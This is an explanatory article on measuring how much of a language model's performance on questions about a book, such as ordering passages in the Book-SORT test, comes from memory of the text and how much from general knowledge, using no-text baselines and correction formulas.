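# Controlling for commonsense knowledge when testing whether a language model remembers a specific text

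## Why can a model answer questions about a text it has never read?

A large language model is a computer program that can answer questions in ordinary prose after developers train it on a large amount of text. A sensible person can work out the answers to many questions about a novel without reading it, and a model trained on millions of other texts can often do the same. Researchers who want to know whether a model remembers a particular text, such as a novel, therefore need to do more than ask questions about it and count the correct answers.

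If one passage of a story has a man called John ordering lasagna and another has him paying and leaving the restaurant, almost anyone will say that the ordering came first, and will almost always be right. Bower, Black and Turner (1979) used this story in *Scripts in Memory for Text* to show how much readers fill in. But someone who has not read Agatha Christie's detective novel *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd* can only guess which of these two lines comes first: "Mademoiselle, it is of no importance what I think" or "I saw the reflection of that thought in Poirot's next question." The pair is a sample item from the Sequence Order Recall Task, a test that Pink, Vo and colleagues built from passages of books in *Assessing Episodic Memory in LLMs with Sequence Order Recall Tasks* (2024).

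A correct answer about the lasagna is no evidence that the model has read the text, and one about Poirot is only weak evidence because a guess would be right half the time. Guessing would get ten questions like the Poirot one right in a row only about once in a thousand attempts.

### Two sources of an answer

A language model writes one word, or piece of a word, at a time. At each step, it uses the text so far to compute a probability for each possible next one, then chooses one of them. The result depends on the prompt, which is the text a user gives the model, and on the model's weights. The weights are numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts until the model predicts its training texts well.

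A book can reach a model in two ways. Someone can paste some or all of it into the prompt. The model's use of that text is called in-context memory, and it lasts only as long as the prompt. The book can also be among the training texts, and whatever information about it the weights then store is called parametric memory. Researchers sometimes add a book to a model's training on purpose by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a small, chosen set of texts.

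Text-specific memory is information a model has only because it encountered a particular text, by either route. General knowledge is what the model can use to answer a question without that text: facts, commonsense, the typical order of events, and storytelling conventions. The same weights store general knowledge and parametric memory, and nothing in the weights distinguishes them.

In 1972, the psychologist Endel Tulving proposed a related distinction in human memory, between episodic memory, which stores personal events and their relations in time and space, and semantic memory, which is a person's organised knowledge of words, meanings and rules. Remembering that the lasagna came before the phone call last Tuesday is episodic, while knowing what lasagna is, or that people pay for it, is semantic.

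Episodic and semantic memory were never easy to test separately. Renoult and Rugg, in *An historical perspective on Endel Tulving's episodic-semantic distinction*, point out that Tulving's 1972 chapter already allowed for participants who guess from semantic memory in a test of episodic memory. Psychologists now widely accept that memory tests are not "process-pure", meaning that more than one kind of memory can produce the same correct answer. Tulving's chapter also held that semantic memory keeps no record of how its contents were acquired. An experimenter who hands out a list of words can compare it with what participants recall. There is usually no such list for knowledge that people picked up over a lifetime, and much the same is true for a model whose training texts nobody outside the developer has seen.

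The parallel with models is loose in one respect, because text-specific memory depends on where the information came from, whatever form it takes. A reader may know who killed Roger Ackroyd without remembering reading the book. The reader now holds this as a fact rather than an episode, but it is still text-specific memory if it came from the book.

### Clues open to someone who has not read the book

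Someone who has to put two passages of an unread story in order has several things to go on.

- Event-order knowledge is the part of general knowledge that tells which events usually come before which. People order before they pay, and, in an example from Pink and colleagues, lunch happens before dinner.
- Causes come before effects even where no routine connects them. If a man falls off a horse in one passage and limps in the other, the fall probably came first.
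- Authors tend to give a full name and a description when a character first appears. "Edith Crane, a retired schoolteacher" is likely to stand earlier than "Edith put the kettle on."
- Openings and endings have their own tone. Bower and colleagues describe a general story order that starts with a setting and an event that gives somebody a goal, and runs through plans and attempts to a resolution. A passage that introduces a village and its weather sounds like the start of that order, and a farewell sounds like the end.
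- Adjacent passages continue one another, as a reply continues a question. ChapterBreak, an earlier test for language models, relies on this kind of continuity: the model has to pick out the true next chapter from several chapter openings. The clue weakens as the distance between the passages grows.

A text may not tell events in the order they happened. Sports reports, as Bower and colleagues note, give the final score before they describe the play. A detective novel may not reveal the murderer's preparations until the last chapter. Putting causes first would then give the wrong order, but a guesser who knows the genre would still get it right. Knowledge of storytelling habits is general knowledge too, and for novels it may matter as much as knowledge of restaurants.

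A model can partly reconstruct the order of a short story it has never read. In *Modal Logic Neural Networks* (2025), a small model learned to unscramble five-sentence stories about everyday life and was then tested on new ones. It put 76.5% of sentence pairs in the right order, where guessing gives 50%, and recovered the whole order of a story 23.5% of the time, against a chance of 1 in 120. Ordering the sentences by similarity of meaning did no better than chance, so the model's advantage came from some cue about sequence rather than from shared subject matter. It could not have come from memory of the test stories, because they were new. But these stories are full of routine events and their sentences are close together, so they offer many more clues to order than two passages a hundred pages apart in a novel.

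The same exercise can test either memory of a text or commonsense knowledge. In *BeDiscovER*, Li and Carenini (2025) have models reorder the sentences of short stories, scientific abstracts and film plots to measure commonsense and a grasp of logic and rhetoric. If a model had memorised the film plots, its score on them would not be a reliable measure of those abilities.

Besides using clues, a model may prefer option A whatever it contains, a habit that carries no information about the story. Pink and colleagues dealt with this by making A and B the correct answer equally often, so a model that always answers A scores exactly 50%. Suppose a model can work out the order in 40 pairs out of 100 and answers A for the other 60. On a balanced test, it gets about 30 of those 60 right and scores about 70%. If A were correct for 45 of the 60, the model would score 85% without knowing any more about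 the story.

### Human readers mix the two sources

People mix what they read with what they already knew, and experiments on human readers show how. Much of this research concerns scripts, Roger Schank and Robert Abelson's term for a person's stored outline of a routine, with its usual roles, props and order of actions. To check that people share such outlines, Bower and colleagues first asked students to list, in order, about twenty things that people do when they visit a doctor, eat at a restaurant and so on. The restaurant lists contained 730 actions in all, and only four were actions that no other student listed.

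In a later experiment, 45 students read 18 short stories, each of which mentioned some of the actions in a script and left out others. Half an hour later they rated test sentences from 1 (very sure they had not read it) to 7 (very sure they had). Sentences from the stories averaged 5.46. Actions that belonged to the script but were left out of the story averaged 3.91, far above the 1.71 for other false sentences. The students remembered some of what they had read, since those sentences scored highest, but they also partly "recognised" actions they had only assumed. Reading a second story with the same script, such as a visit to the dentist as well as a visit to the doctor, raised the rating for left-out actions to 4.62. If one extra story has that effect on a student, thousands of restaurant scenes may have a similar or stronger effect on a model.

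Another experiment in the series dealt with order itself. Twelve students studied decks of twelve cards, with one action on each card, and then tried to rebuild each deck after the experimenter had shuffled it. Some decks described things with no fixed order, such as the acts in a circus ring. Others described an ordered routine, such as a lecture or a birthday party, but with four of the twelve actions out of place. The share of cards that the students returned to exactly the position they had studied was as follows:

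| Cards | Exact position recalled |
|---|---|
| Ordered routine, action in its usual place | 50% |
| No usual order | 30% |
| Ordered routine, action out of place | 18% |

The misplaced actions also drifted. On average they moved about 48% of the way back to where the routine would have put them.

The 30% is roughly how accurately the students placed cards from memory when no script helped or hindered them. They did 20 points better where the deck and script agreed, but that gain is weak evidence of memory, because someone who had never seen the deck could also have put those cards in their usual places. The 18% score on the misplaced cards is low, but it is better evidence of memory, because knowledge of the routine cannot explain correct placements that go against it.

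How much readers rely on a script depends on what they have noticed about the material. When Bower and colleagues first tried the card experiment, they scrambled all twelve actions, and the drift did not appear. The students remembered that everything had been mixed up, and where they had forgotten the order, they made up another mixed-up one. The time since reading also matters. Bellezza and Bower (1981) describe an experiment by Graesser and colleagues in which people recalled typical script actions less well than untypical ones straight after reading, but better a week later, as we would expect if people fill gaps from general knowledge as their memory of the text fades.

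People tend to retell a whole story in its usual order even when they read it completely scrambled. *Large-scale study of human memory for meaningful narratives* (Georgiou, Can and colleagues, 2023) used eight stories of 18 to 130 clauses, modelled on real people's spoken accounts of dramatic experiences, with roughly 200 participants for each story. Half of the participants retold the story, and half judged whether particular clauses had been in it. Another group took the same tests after reading the clauses in random order. They recalled much less, and the order of their retelling was closer to the original story, which they had never seen, than to the scrambled version they had read. The result probably differs from that of the failed card experiment because Bower's students had to reproduce the order of a deck, whereas these participants had to retell a story in a way that made sense.

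Recognition hardly suffered from the scrambling. To measure it, Georgiou and colleagues needed to remove correct answers that came from guessing, so they mixed the true clauses with lures, which are invented clauses that would have fitted the story. Let P_h be the share of true clauses that readers accept, P_f the share of lures that they accept, and m the share of the story's clauses that they have actually retained. The calculation assumes that readers always accept a clause they retain, and accept the others only as often as they accept lures. Then

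P_h = m + (1 − m) × P_f, which gives m = (P_h − P_f) / (1 − P_f).

If readers accept 80% of the true clauses and 20% of the lures, the estimate is 0.6 / 0.8, or 75% retained. If they accept 50% of the lures instead, the estimate falls to 60%. The correction depends on plausible lures. If a lure is so clumsy that no reader would accept it, P_f is too small and the estimate counts general knowledge as memory.

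Meaning can distort memory for order when related items tend to appear close together. Soldan and Zoellner (2026) showed people sequences of 28 pictures of objects from six categories, such as animals or furniture. Participants then saw one picture from the sequence and had to say which of two others had appeared closer to it in time. In the first experiment, pictures of the same category tended to appear near one another. The odds of a correct answer were 1.87 times as high when the right choice shared a category with the first picture as when the wrong choice did. In the second experiment, the categories came in random order and the effect vanished, although overall accuracy was nearly the same (66%, against 68% in the first). So people did not simply pick the related picture every time. The two experiments ran separately and used pictures, so they apply to books only by analogy. But a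 novel resembles the clustered sequence because scenes with the same people in the same place tend to appear together.

Models can also let general knowledge override what is in the prompt. In *What Happens When*, Ahn, Choi and colleagues (2025) gave three 2024 models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) instructional videos of three to six events and asked for the order of the events. They then shuffled the events within each video and asked again. On one of the two collections of videos, GPT-4o got the full order right for 40.8% of the originals and 2.1% of the shuffled versions. When a model ordered the original correctly and the shuffled version wrongly, it gave the same order both times in 78% to 93% of cases, depending on the model and the collection. For example, one shuffled video about making a campfire began with the burnt ashes and ended with the arranging of the stones,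 but GPT-4o still put the stones first and the ashes last.

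## How does a comparison without the text isolate memory of it?

Researchers can ask a model the same questions with and without the text, then subtract the score without it from the score with it. If general knowledge helps equally both times, it cancels out, and the difference is what the text contributed. This doesn't show where any single correct answer came from.

Scientists have used this kind of subtraction to study the mind since the 1860s, when the Dutch physiologist Franciscus Donders timed people as they responded to a signal, then timed them again when they also had to choose between responses. He took the extra time as the time needed for choosing. As Alexander, Trengove and van Leeuwen (2015) explain in *Donders is dead*, this works only if the times for the separate steps add up to the total. Similarly, in a memory test, access to the text must add information without changing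 how the model uses general knowledge. A long text in the prompt could break that condition by distracting the model from things it would otherwise have worked out.

### Changing only access to the text

To test in-context memory, researchers fix the questions and correct answers in advance. They put the text in the prompt, add a question and record whether the model answers correctly. Then they ask the same model the same question in a new context, without the text. They keep the instructions, the order of the options, the generation settings and the scoring rule the same, so each question has two results that they can compare. In *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, Xia (2026) ran comparisons of this kind on five models, changing only the evidence in the prompt.

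The prompts with and without the text must otherwise use the same wording, because wording can change how much a model relies on a passage. *FutureBench* (2026) measured how often five models adopted a false answer from a passage. On the same 902 items, switching from a prompt labelled "Passage-first" to one labelled "Verify" lowered the rate in all five models. If the with-text prompt began "Use the passage below" and the no-text prompt began "Give your best guess", some of the difference in scores could come from those phrases.

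For the book-order test, Pink and colleagues tried 12 wordings on 400 separate pairs of passages and kept the best one for each model. This does no harm if both conditions use the same wording, but a wording chosen because it works well with the text may work less well without it.

A test of parametric memory compares two versions of a model, one trained on the text and one not, and keeping everything else equal is harder.

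### Why chance level is the wrong zero

Chance level depends only on the number of options, while the no-text baseline also depends on how much the questions reveal about the answers and how much the model knows. In Xia's example, two systems both score 0.60 with the text, but without it one scores 0.10 and the other 0.50. The text raised the first system's score by 0.50 and the second's by only 0.10, but a comparison with chance would give both the same result.

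Open-ended questions show the problem most clearly, because blind guessing almost never answers them correctly. In *OKBench* (2025), Gemma 3 27B answered 17.19% of such questions correctly without any passage and 89.79% with the passage that contained the answer. Using chance as the baseline would attribute nearly all of the 89.79% to the passage, including answers the model could give without it. The baseline also has to come from the model being tested, because models differ in how much they can answer without a passage. Llama 3.1 8B answered only 2.68% of the same questions correctly that way.

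A no-text baseline can fall below chance. Suppose the passages come from a novel that often reveals causes after their effects. A model that always puts causes first might get only 40% of the pairs right without the text. If it scores 55% with the text, it has gained 15 points, but a comparison with chance (50%) would show a gain of only 5.

The baseline measures general knowledge alone only if the model was never trained on the text. *SagaScale* (2026), a test built from full-length novels, includes a closed-book condition in which models answer without access to the books. If a model was trained on one of those novels, its closed-book score already includes some parametric memory of it. Subtracting that score from the open-book score removes this memory along with the general knowledge, so the difference measures only the benefit of having the book in the prompt.

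### From a gain in accuracy to a share of items

A gain of 10 points means more when the baseline is 0.90 than when it is 0.50, because there was less room to improve. The formula that Georgiou and colleagues used for recognition takes this into account if the no-text score replaces the share of lures that readers accepted. Let a be accuracy with the text, g accuracy without it, and m the share of items that the model remembers from the text. Assume that it always answers remembered items correctly and answers the others exactly as well as it would have done without the text. Then

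a = m + (1 − m)g, which gives m = (a − g) / (1 − g).

If a = 0.80 and g = 0.70 (invented numbers), then m = 0.10 / 0.30, or about 0.33. Out of 100 items, the model remembers about 33 and gets about 47 of the other 67 right from general knowledge, for a total of 80. Assuming that g was at the chance level of 0.50 would give m = 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.60, nearly double the estimate.

Examiners have long used the chance-level version, called "correction for guessing". *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests (Correction for Guessing)* (Frary, 1988) gives the corrected score as R − W/(C − 1), where R is the number of right answers, W the number of wrong answers and C the number of options per question. On a test of 100 two-option questions, a student who gets 80 right and 20 wrong receives 80 − 20 = 60 out of 100, which is the 0.60 above.

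The examiners' formula assumes that people either know an answer or guess at random among all the options. Frary calls its usual name a severe misnomer, because people often know enough to rule out some options. Suppose a student knows none of the answers to 15 four-option questions but can eliminate one wrong option each time. On average the student gets 5 right and 10 wrong, and scores 5 − 10/3, or about 1.7 points, instead of the intended zero. Knowing the order in which events usually happen gives a model the same kind of advantage in a book test, and a correction based on chance counts that advantage as memory.

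Replacing theoretical chance with a measured baseline removes this error, and scientists in other fields do the same. Toxicologists, for instance, know that some animals in an experiment would have died without the treatment. *Biocontrol of invasive pheretimoid earthworms using Beauveria bassiana*, a study of a fungus used to kill worms, subtracts the death rate of untreated worms from that of treated worms and divides by the share of untreated worms that survived. The death rate of untreated worms corresponds to the no-text baseline. If 10% of the untreated worms and 55% of the treated ones die, the corrected death rate is 0.45 / 0.90, or 50%.

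The equation for a also appears in research on how people judge causes, where it is called the "noisy-OR" rule. Under this rule, an effect occurs if at least one of its causes succeeds in producing it. Liljeholm (2015), in *How multiple causes combine*, explains that the causes can be separated only if they occur independently and each has the same influence whether or not the other is present. Here the two causes of a correct answer are memory and general knowledge. The formula therefore goes wrong if the model tends to remember the items it could have guessed anyway, or if access to the text changes how well it guesses the rest. Liljeholm also notes that if one cause already produces the effect every time, the other's contribution can't be observed. In this case, if a model gets every question right without the text, the formula divides zero by zero.

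Memory may also come in degrees, but the formula treats each item as either remembered or not. Suppose access to the text leaves a faint trace that raises the chance of a correct answer from 70% to 80% on every item. The formula again gives 0.33, although the model fully remembers none of the items. *Signal Detection Theoretic Estimates of the Murine Absolute Visual Threshold*, a study of the faintest light mice can detect, contrasts two theories that differ on this point. High-threshold theory treats errors of this kind as random guesses and corrects for them with the same formula. Signal detection theory assumes the observer sets a criterion for how much evidence is enough. A safer reading of m is the share of fully remembered items that would produce the observed gain.

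Nor does a text in the prompt guarantee a correct answer, since a model may misread even a short passage. Xia therefore replaces the 1 in the denominator with the score that the model reaches when the prompt contains only the passages needed for the answer:

(score with the full text − score without it) / (score with the needed passages only − score without them).

Two models that each gain 0.30 from a long text may differ on this measure. If the needed passages alone would bring one model a gain of 0.40 and the other a gain of 0.80, the long text gives the first 75% of that gain and the second 37.5%. The ratio is negative when the long text makes the answers worse, and it can exceed 1 when the surrounding text helps. If the needed passages bring no gain, the ratio has no meaning, and Xia marks these cases as invalid. The measure describes changes in scores, and Xia does not claim that it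 shows what happens inside the model.

### When the model remembers mostly easy or mostly hard items

The formula uses one value of g for the whole test, but some items are much easier to guess than others. Suppose a model without the text gets half of the items right 90% of the time and the other half 50% of the time, so that g is 0.70 overall. Suppose also that with the text it truly remembers one third of all items. The estimate then depends on where the remembered items lie:

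| Remembered items | Accuracy with text, easy half | Accuracy with text, hard half | Overall accuracy (a) | Estimated m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| All in the easy half | 0.97 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.11 |
| All in the hard half | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.56 |

These are invented numbers, and the true share is one third in every row. The estimate varies fivefold because memory can raise accuracy by only 0.10 on an easy item but by 0.50 on a hard one. If item i has a baseline of gᵢ and a probability mᵢ of being remembered, the formula in effect calculates

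m = Σ mᵢ(1 − gᵢ) / Σ(1 − gᵢ),

a weighted average in which each hard item here counts five times as much as each easy one.

Remembered items may well cluster in real tests. Readers in Graesser and colleagues' experiment at first recalled untypical actions, which general knowledge cannot supply, better than typical ones. If models did the same, a single overall estimate of memory would be too high.

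Researchers can avoid the problem by applying the formula to each half separately. When all the remembered items are easy, the easy half gives (0.967 − 0.90) / 0.10 = 0.67 and the hard half gives zero, so the average is the correct 0.33. Researchers should therefore report results by item difficulty as well as in total. The estimate for easy items is less certain because its small denominator magnifies errors. A chance error of one percentage point in the with-text score changes m by 10 points in the easy half and by 2 in the hard half.

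Researchers should not sort items by difficulty using the same no-text answers that serve as the baseline. If they call an item "hard" whenever the model got it wrong without the text, baseline accuracy on the hard items is automatically zero. If the model was only guessing between two options, a second run without the text would get about half of those items right, and the improvement would look like memory. Researchers can instead sort by something they know beforehand, such as the distance between the passages, or by the answers of other models that lacked the text. They can also estimate each item's difficulty with a statistical model. *Bayesian modeling of item heterogeneity in dichotomous recognition memory data* does this for human recognition tests, using a model of remembering and guessing in which both the person's ability and the item's difficulty affect memory.

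### Could the difference be luck?

Some answers will differ between two runs even if the text has no effect. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) includes a retest with an unchanged prompt. In one set of 18 flawed items, Anthropic's Opus 5 rejected 9 the first time and 8 the second, but it gave the same verdict on only 11. If a model gets a question right only with the text, that is therefore weak evidence that it remembers the answer.

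McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, compares the number of changes in each direction. Suppose that of 1,000 questions a model gets 660 right in both conditions, 240 wrong in both, 60 right only with the text and 40 right only without it. Its scores are 72% and 70%. The test ignores the 900 questions where the text made no difference. If changes in either direction were equally likely, the other 100 should split about evenly. With b and c for the two counts, the statistic is

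(b − c)² / (b + c) = (60 − 40)² / 100 = 4.0.

If the text had no effect, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4.6% of the time (p ≈ 0.046). Researchers often call a result statistically significant when this probability is below 5%.

Treating 72% and 70% as scores on two unrelated sets of 1,000 questions would give a p-value of about 0.32. Pairing helps because it removes differences in question difficulty, which affect both conditions alike. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) examined 40 comparisons between models on a public leaderboard and found that the usual formula for unpaired scores required a median of 2.15 times as many questions as the paired test.

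The example's p-value is close to 5%, where the choice of test version can change the conclusion. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) compared five versions across 9,595 scenarios in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*. The "mid-p" version never produced more than 5% false alarms in those scenarios, and it also gives about 0.046 for a split of 60 to 40. The "exact" version gives about 0.057. They advise against the exact version because it is too cautious. With up to 100 pairs, its false-alarm rate barely rises above 3%, when it should be 5%. The versions can also disagree on large tests. Kotawala cites a gap of 0.46 points between two models on 10,042 questions, for which two versions gave p-values of 0.049 and 0.054.

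The p-value does not measure how much a model remembers, so that estimate has to come from the correction formula. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) works through an example with 20 items, in which one method corrects eight of the other's errors and introduces one. The exact test gives a p-value of about 0.039, close to that of the 60-to-40 split, but accuracy improves by 35 points rather than 2. For the 1,000 questions above, the correction formula gives m = 0.02 / 0.30 ≈ 0.067, or about 67 remembered items. The model would have got about 47 of those right anyway, so the net gain is only 20.

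McNemar's test also assumes that the questions are independent. In the book-order test, Pink and colleagues drew four pairs of passages from each excerpt, and a model that misunderstands an excerpt may get several of those pairs wrong. The test then understates the uncertainty. When Kotawala accounted for questions being grouped by subject in another test, the number of neighbouring leaderboard positions that the data could not reliably separate rose from four out of nine to six. For books, researchers can treat each excerpt or each whole book as the independent unit.

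### What to put in place of the text

The simplest no-text condition leaves the text's place in the prompt empty. Besides removing the information in the text, this makes the prompt much shorter and removes the book's names and style. Other baselines keep some of these features.

| In place of the text | Explanation that a gain over this baseline rules out | Explanation that remains |
|---|---|---|
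| Nothing | General knowledge alone | Some other effect of a long prompt |
| Unrelated text of equal length | Prompt length alone | Familiarity with the book's characters, setting and style |
| Another part of the same book | Familiarity with characters, setting and style | Knowledge of the plot in outline |
| A summary | The plot outline, as far as the summary gives it | Details and exact wording from the text |
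| The text in scrambled order | Knowledge of the book's words, facts and characters without their order | Harm from a misleading order in the baseline |

An empty prompt and an unrelated text can give different baselines even for very simple questions. In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) had models complete "The capital of Germany is". Putting "Computers are useful" in front lowered the raw score for "Berlin" by 1.1. Models convert these scores into probabilities, and if the scores of all other words stayed the same, this drop would cut the odds of "Berlin" to about a third of what they were. A longer sentence about computers lowered the score by 2.3. "The capital of France is Paris" raised it by 1.8, although it contains no information about Germany.

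Suppose a model scores 0.80 with the book excerpt, 0.70 with no text and 0.66 with an unrelated text. If the excerpt distracts the model as much as the unrelated text does, the fairer estimate of the gain is 0.14. If the unrelated text is more distracting, 0.14 is too high. Reporting both differences, 0.10 and 0.14, shows how much the estimate depends on the choice of baseline.

In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Liu (2026) found that the kind of filler in a prompt mattered more than its length. Liu hid a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in a long prompt and asked small models for the code. The accuracy of one model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, stayed at or above 0.96 with up to 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of neutral filler. With similar statements about secret codes as filler, its accuracy fell to between 0.11 and 0.21 in prompts of 8,000 tokens or more. Most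 of the loss came from statements that gave a different code for the same thing.

Blank space is a poor substitute for neutral text. On a general-knowledge exam, the same model scored 59.1% with no filler, 57.5% after about 4,000 tokens of neutral text and 36.0% after the same amount of whitespace. Padding a baseline with whitespace could therefore make the real text look much more useful than it was. Liu recommends a control with visible, neutral text for any claim about the effect of length. The models in these retrieval tests had at most 3 billion weights, and larger ones may be less sensitive.

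Another part of the same book is more like Liu's competing statements than like neutral filler, because it has the same people in similar situations. It may therefore confuse a model that is looking for a particular scene. It may also give away some of the answer. If a character is a widow in a later chapter, the model can infer from that chapter that a passage in which she lives alone probably comes late. It can also infer that her wedding probably comes before her husband's funeral, but it could have guessed that without the chapter. The score with another part of the book can therefore be higher or lower than the score with no text.

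A summary deliberately gives the model information specific to the text. If the model answers questions as well with a two-page summary as with the novel, it may have needed only secondhand knowledge of the plot. If it scores higher with the novel, the difference comes from something the summary leaves out. That difference understates how much the model took from the novel, because subtracting the summary score also removes credit for knowing the main events, which a reader of the novel would remember too.

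When the questions are about order, the scrambled text is the closest match because it contains every word of the original. Researchers still have to choose how large the shuffled pieces should be. Shuffled chapters keep the order of events within each chapter, and even a single shuffled sentence may contain a clue to order, such as "The next morning". Scrambling can also lower the baseline too far. If a model follows the order in the prompt, and the shuffling reverses half of the pairs of events, it will score 50%, even if it would have scored 70% with no text. A score of 80% with the original text is then 30 points above the scrambled baseline but only 10 points above the no-text baseline. The 20-point difference comes from general knowledge that the model didn't use when given the scrambled text.

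Something similar happened when Pink and colleagues had a search program pick two short passages from the book and put the closer match first, regardless of their order in the book. Models scored between 55% and 67%, while one of them reached about 90% on pairs where the program had found the right passages and the researchers had put them in book order. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of order, because the lower scores also include cases where the search found the wrong passages. To separate the two causes, researchers would have to give a model the same correct passages in both orders. They would also have to ask the same questions without any passages, to see whether the model scores lower with passages in the wrong order than with no text.

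## Can a model put passages from an unread novel in order?

Models from 2024 could order passages from an unread novel only slightly better than by guessing. Pink and colleagues tested eleven of them on Book-SORT, a set of passage pairs they built for the Sequence Order Recall Task. Without access to the books, the models picked the earlier passage between 49% and 57% of the time. When the prompt included a short excerpt containing both passages, most scored between 77% and 95%.

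### Nine books and 34,400 pairs

Book-SORT uses nine English-language books from Project Gutenberg, an online library of books whose US copyright has expired. Seven are fiction, including Agatha Christie's *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd*, P. G. Wodehouse's *Money for Nothing* and Radclyffe Hall's *The Well of Loneliness*. The other two are Arthur Eddington's *The Nature of the Physical World* and a short essay on the future of English. According to the *Dataset Card for BookSORT*, the researchers picked Christie's novel for an experiment with human readers. They chose the other eight from books first published in 1928 and released on Project Gutenberg in 2024, and checked that each was a continuous text and not a collection of stories or poems. They used recent releases to reduce the chance that the models had been trained on the books, though they could not rule it out. They also removed chapter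 titles and section numbers, which would have revealed the order.

They cut random excerpts of 250, 1,000, 2,500, 10,000 and 20,000 words from each book, leaving the essay out of the two longest sizes because it has only 9,273 words. They chose four pairs of passages in each excerpt, one from each of four ranges of distance. Distance is measured from the start of one passage to the start of the other, so the nearest pairs are almost adjacent. In a 1,000-word excerpt, the first three ranges end at 250, 333 and 500 words, and the fourth covers distances over 500 words. In a 20,000-word excerpt, the four ranges end at 1,000, 5,000, 10,000 and 16,000 words. Because all four pairs come from the same excerpt, subject matter is less likely to explain a difference in results between near and distant pairs.

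Each passage begins at the start of a sentence and is 20 or 50 words long. The dataset card lists 34,400 pairs for testing and 3,440 for other purposes, such as choosing prompts. Pink and colleagues give the total as about 36,000.

### What the models saw

A typical prompt with the text asks the model to read an extract from a named book thoroughly, and then provides the extract. It next asks the model to recall which of two passages, A or B, came first in the book, shows both passages and repeats the question. The no-text condition measures how well the model can order the passages using commonsense alone. It omits the extract and the request to read it but keeps everything else, including the book's title.

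The models had little or no room to reason in writing about the clues in the passages. For models with downloadable weights, the researchers began the answer with "Answer: Segment" and recorded the model's most probable next word. The researchers could not do this with OpenAI's models, so they let those models write up to 25 tokens and looked for an A or a B. The question always asked which passage came first, because the downloadable models failed when asked which came last, even with the text in the prompt.

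The no-text scores may be too low, and the gain from the text too large, because Pink and colleagues chose the prompt wording for each model by how well the model did with the text in the prompt. Several wordings tell the model to "recall" or "remember" the order, which is odd when it has not seen the book. Asking for its best guess from clues in the passages might have raised the scores. GPT-4, which did best without the text, got a wording that says "select". But GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B got the same wording and scored 51% or 52%, so the word alone does not explain GPT-4's result.

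### Scores with and without the text

In the model names below, the number before "B" gives the size in billions of weights, and the two Mixtral models each combine eight smaller networks. Short excerpts have 250 to 2,500 words, and long ones have 10,000 or 20,000. A dash means that Pink and colleagues give no overall score, usually because the long excerpts do not fit in the model's prompt.

| Model | No text, 20-word passages | No text, 50-word passages | Short excerpt in prompt | Long excerpt in prompt |
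|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 53% | 57% | – | – |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 52% | 55% | 95% | 79% |
| Llama 3 70B | 52% | 54% | 92% | – |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 52% | 54% | 89% | 56% |
| Llama 3 8B | 51% | 52% | 93% | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 52% | 52% | 86% | – |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 51% | 51% | 85% | – |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 51% | 51% | 85% | 65% |
| Llama 2 70B | 51% | 51% | 77% | – |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 50% | 50% | 77% | – |
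| Llama 2 7B | 50% | 49% | 56% | – |

The margins of error on the no-text scores are about one percentage point or less, so 54% is reliably above chance and 51% is barely above it. The larger models did a little better with 50-word passages than with 20-word ones, as expected if they were using clues, since longer passages contain more of them. Even so, general knowledge helped only slightly. Getting 14 of every 100 pairs right from general knowledge and guessing the other 86 would match GPT-4's 57%, the highest score in either no-text column. GPT-4 is the only model without a published with-text score, so its gain from the text is unknown.

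The with-text condition also helps show whether a model can do the task at all. Llama 2 7B scored only 56% when the prompt contained the answer, so it may have been unable to do the task, and its failure without the text is no evidence about its general knowledge. Pink and colleagues also tested two "base" models, which have not been trained to follow instructions. Both scored around chance even with the excerpt in the prompt.

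### Why very near and very distant pairs are easier to guess

Without the text, the models beat chance mainly on pairs that were very close together or very far apart. The near pairs are easier because one passage often continues the other. A sample item on the dataset card has two 20-word passages from *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd* with 12 words between them. One begins with "I asked apprehensively" and includes a request for an introduction. The other begins "You understand the kind of thing I mean." Someone who hasn't read the novel can guess that the request came first, because the speaker in the other passage seems to be explaining something already under discussion.

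Distant pairs offer different clues because more has changed between them. A character may have married, died or come under suspicion, and a passage written as if the reader already knows this probably comes later. The tone of openings and endings can help too. In *Is Everything in Order?* (2021), a model called RE-BART put shuffled sentences back in order. Its accuracy was highest for the first sentence, fell through the middle and rose again towards the end. The researchers suspect that it picked up shallow features of style. In one collection of short stories, for instance, every first sentence contains a proper noun.

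Openings and endings probably explain only part of the effect in Book-SORT, though. The passages in its most distant pairs are 16,000 words apart, less than a quarter of the length of *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd*, so in many of these pairs both passages come from the middle of the book.

Whole chapters offer many more clues than 50-word passages. In *Chapter Ordering in Novels*, Kim and Skiena (2022) shuffled the chapters of more than 9,000 novels, with about twenty chapters each, and tried to recover the original order. Their best methods reached a rank correlation of 0.59 with the true order, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. Very roughly, that means about 70% of chapter pairs were in the right order.

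Programs can also learn the regularities that make this possible. In *GraphLit*, Michel, Epure and colleagues (2026) trained a model on about 20,000 novels, each divided into blocks. Part of the training rewarded the model for giving earlier blocks higher scores, so that sorting the blocks by score would restore the book's order. The models tested on Book-SORT had no such training and saw only two short passages at a time. Their low scores are therefore weak evidence about how well a reader with more of the novel, or a program trained for the task, could work out its order.

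### How much the text added

Mixtral 8x22B had the highest score with short excerpts, a = 0.95. The average of its two no-text scores is g = 0.535. The correction formula then gives

m = (0.95 − 0.535) / (1 − 0.535) = 0.415 / 0.465 ≈ 0.89.

Under the formula's assumptions, the model got the order of about 89% of the pairs from the text. With the chance level of 0.50 as the baseline, the estimate would be 90%, so the correction makes little difference here. It makes slightly more difference for the long excerpts, where a = 0.79 and the estimate is 55%, or 58% with chance as the baseline.

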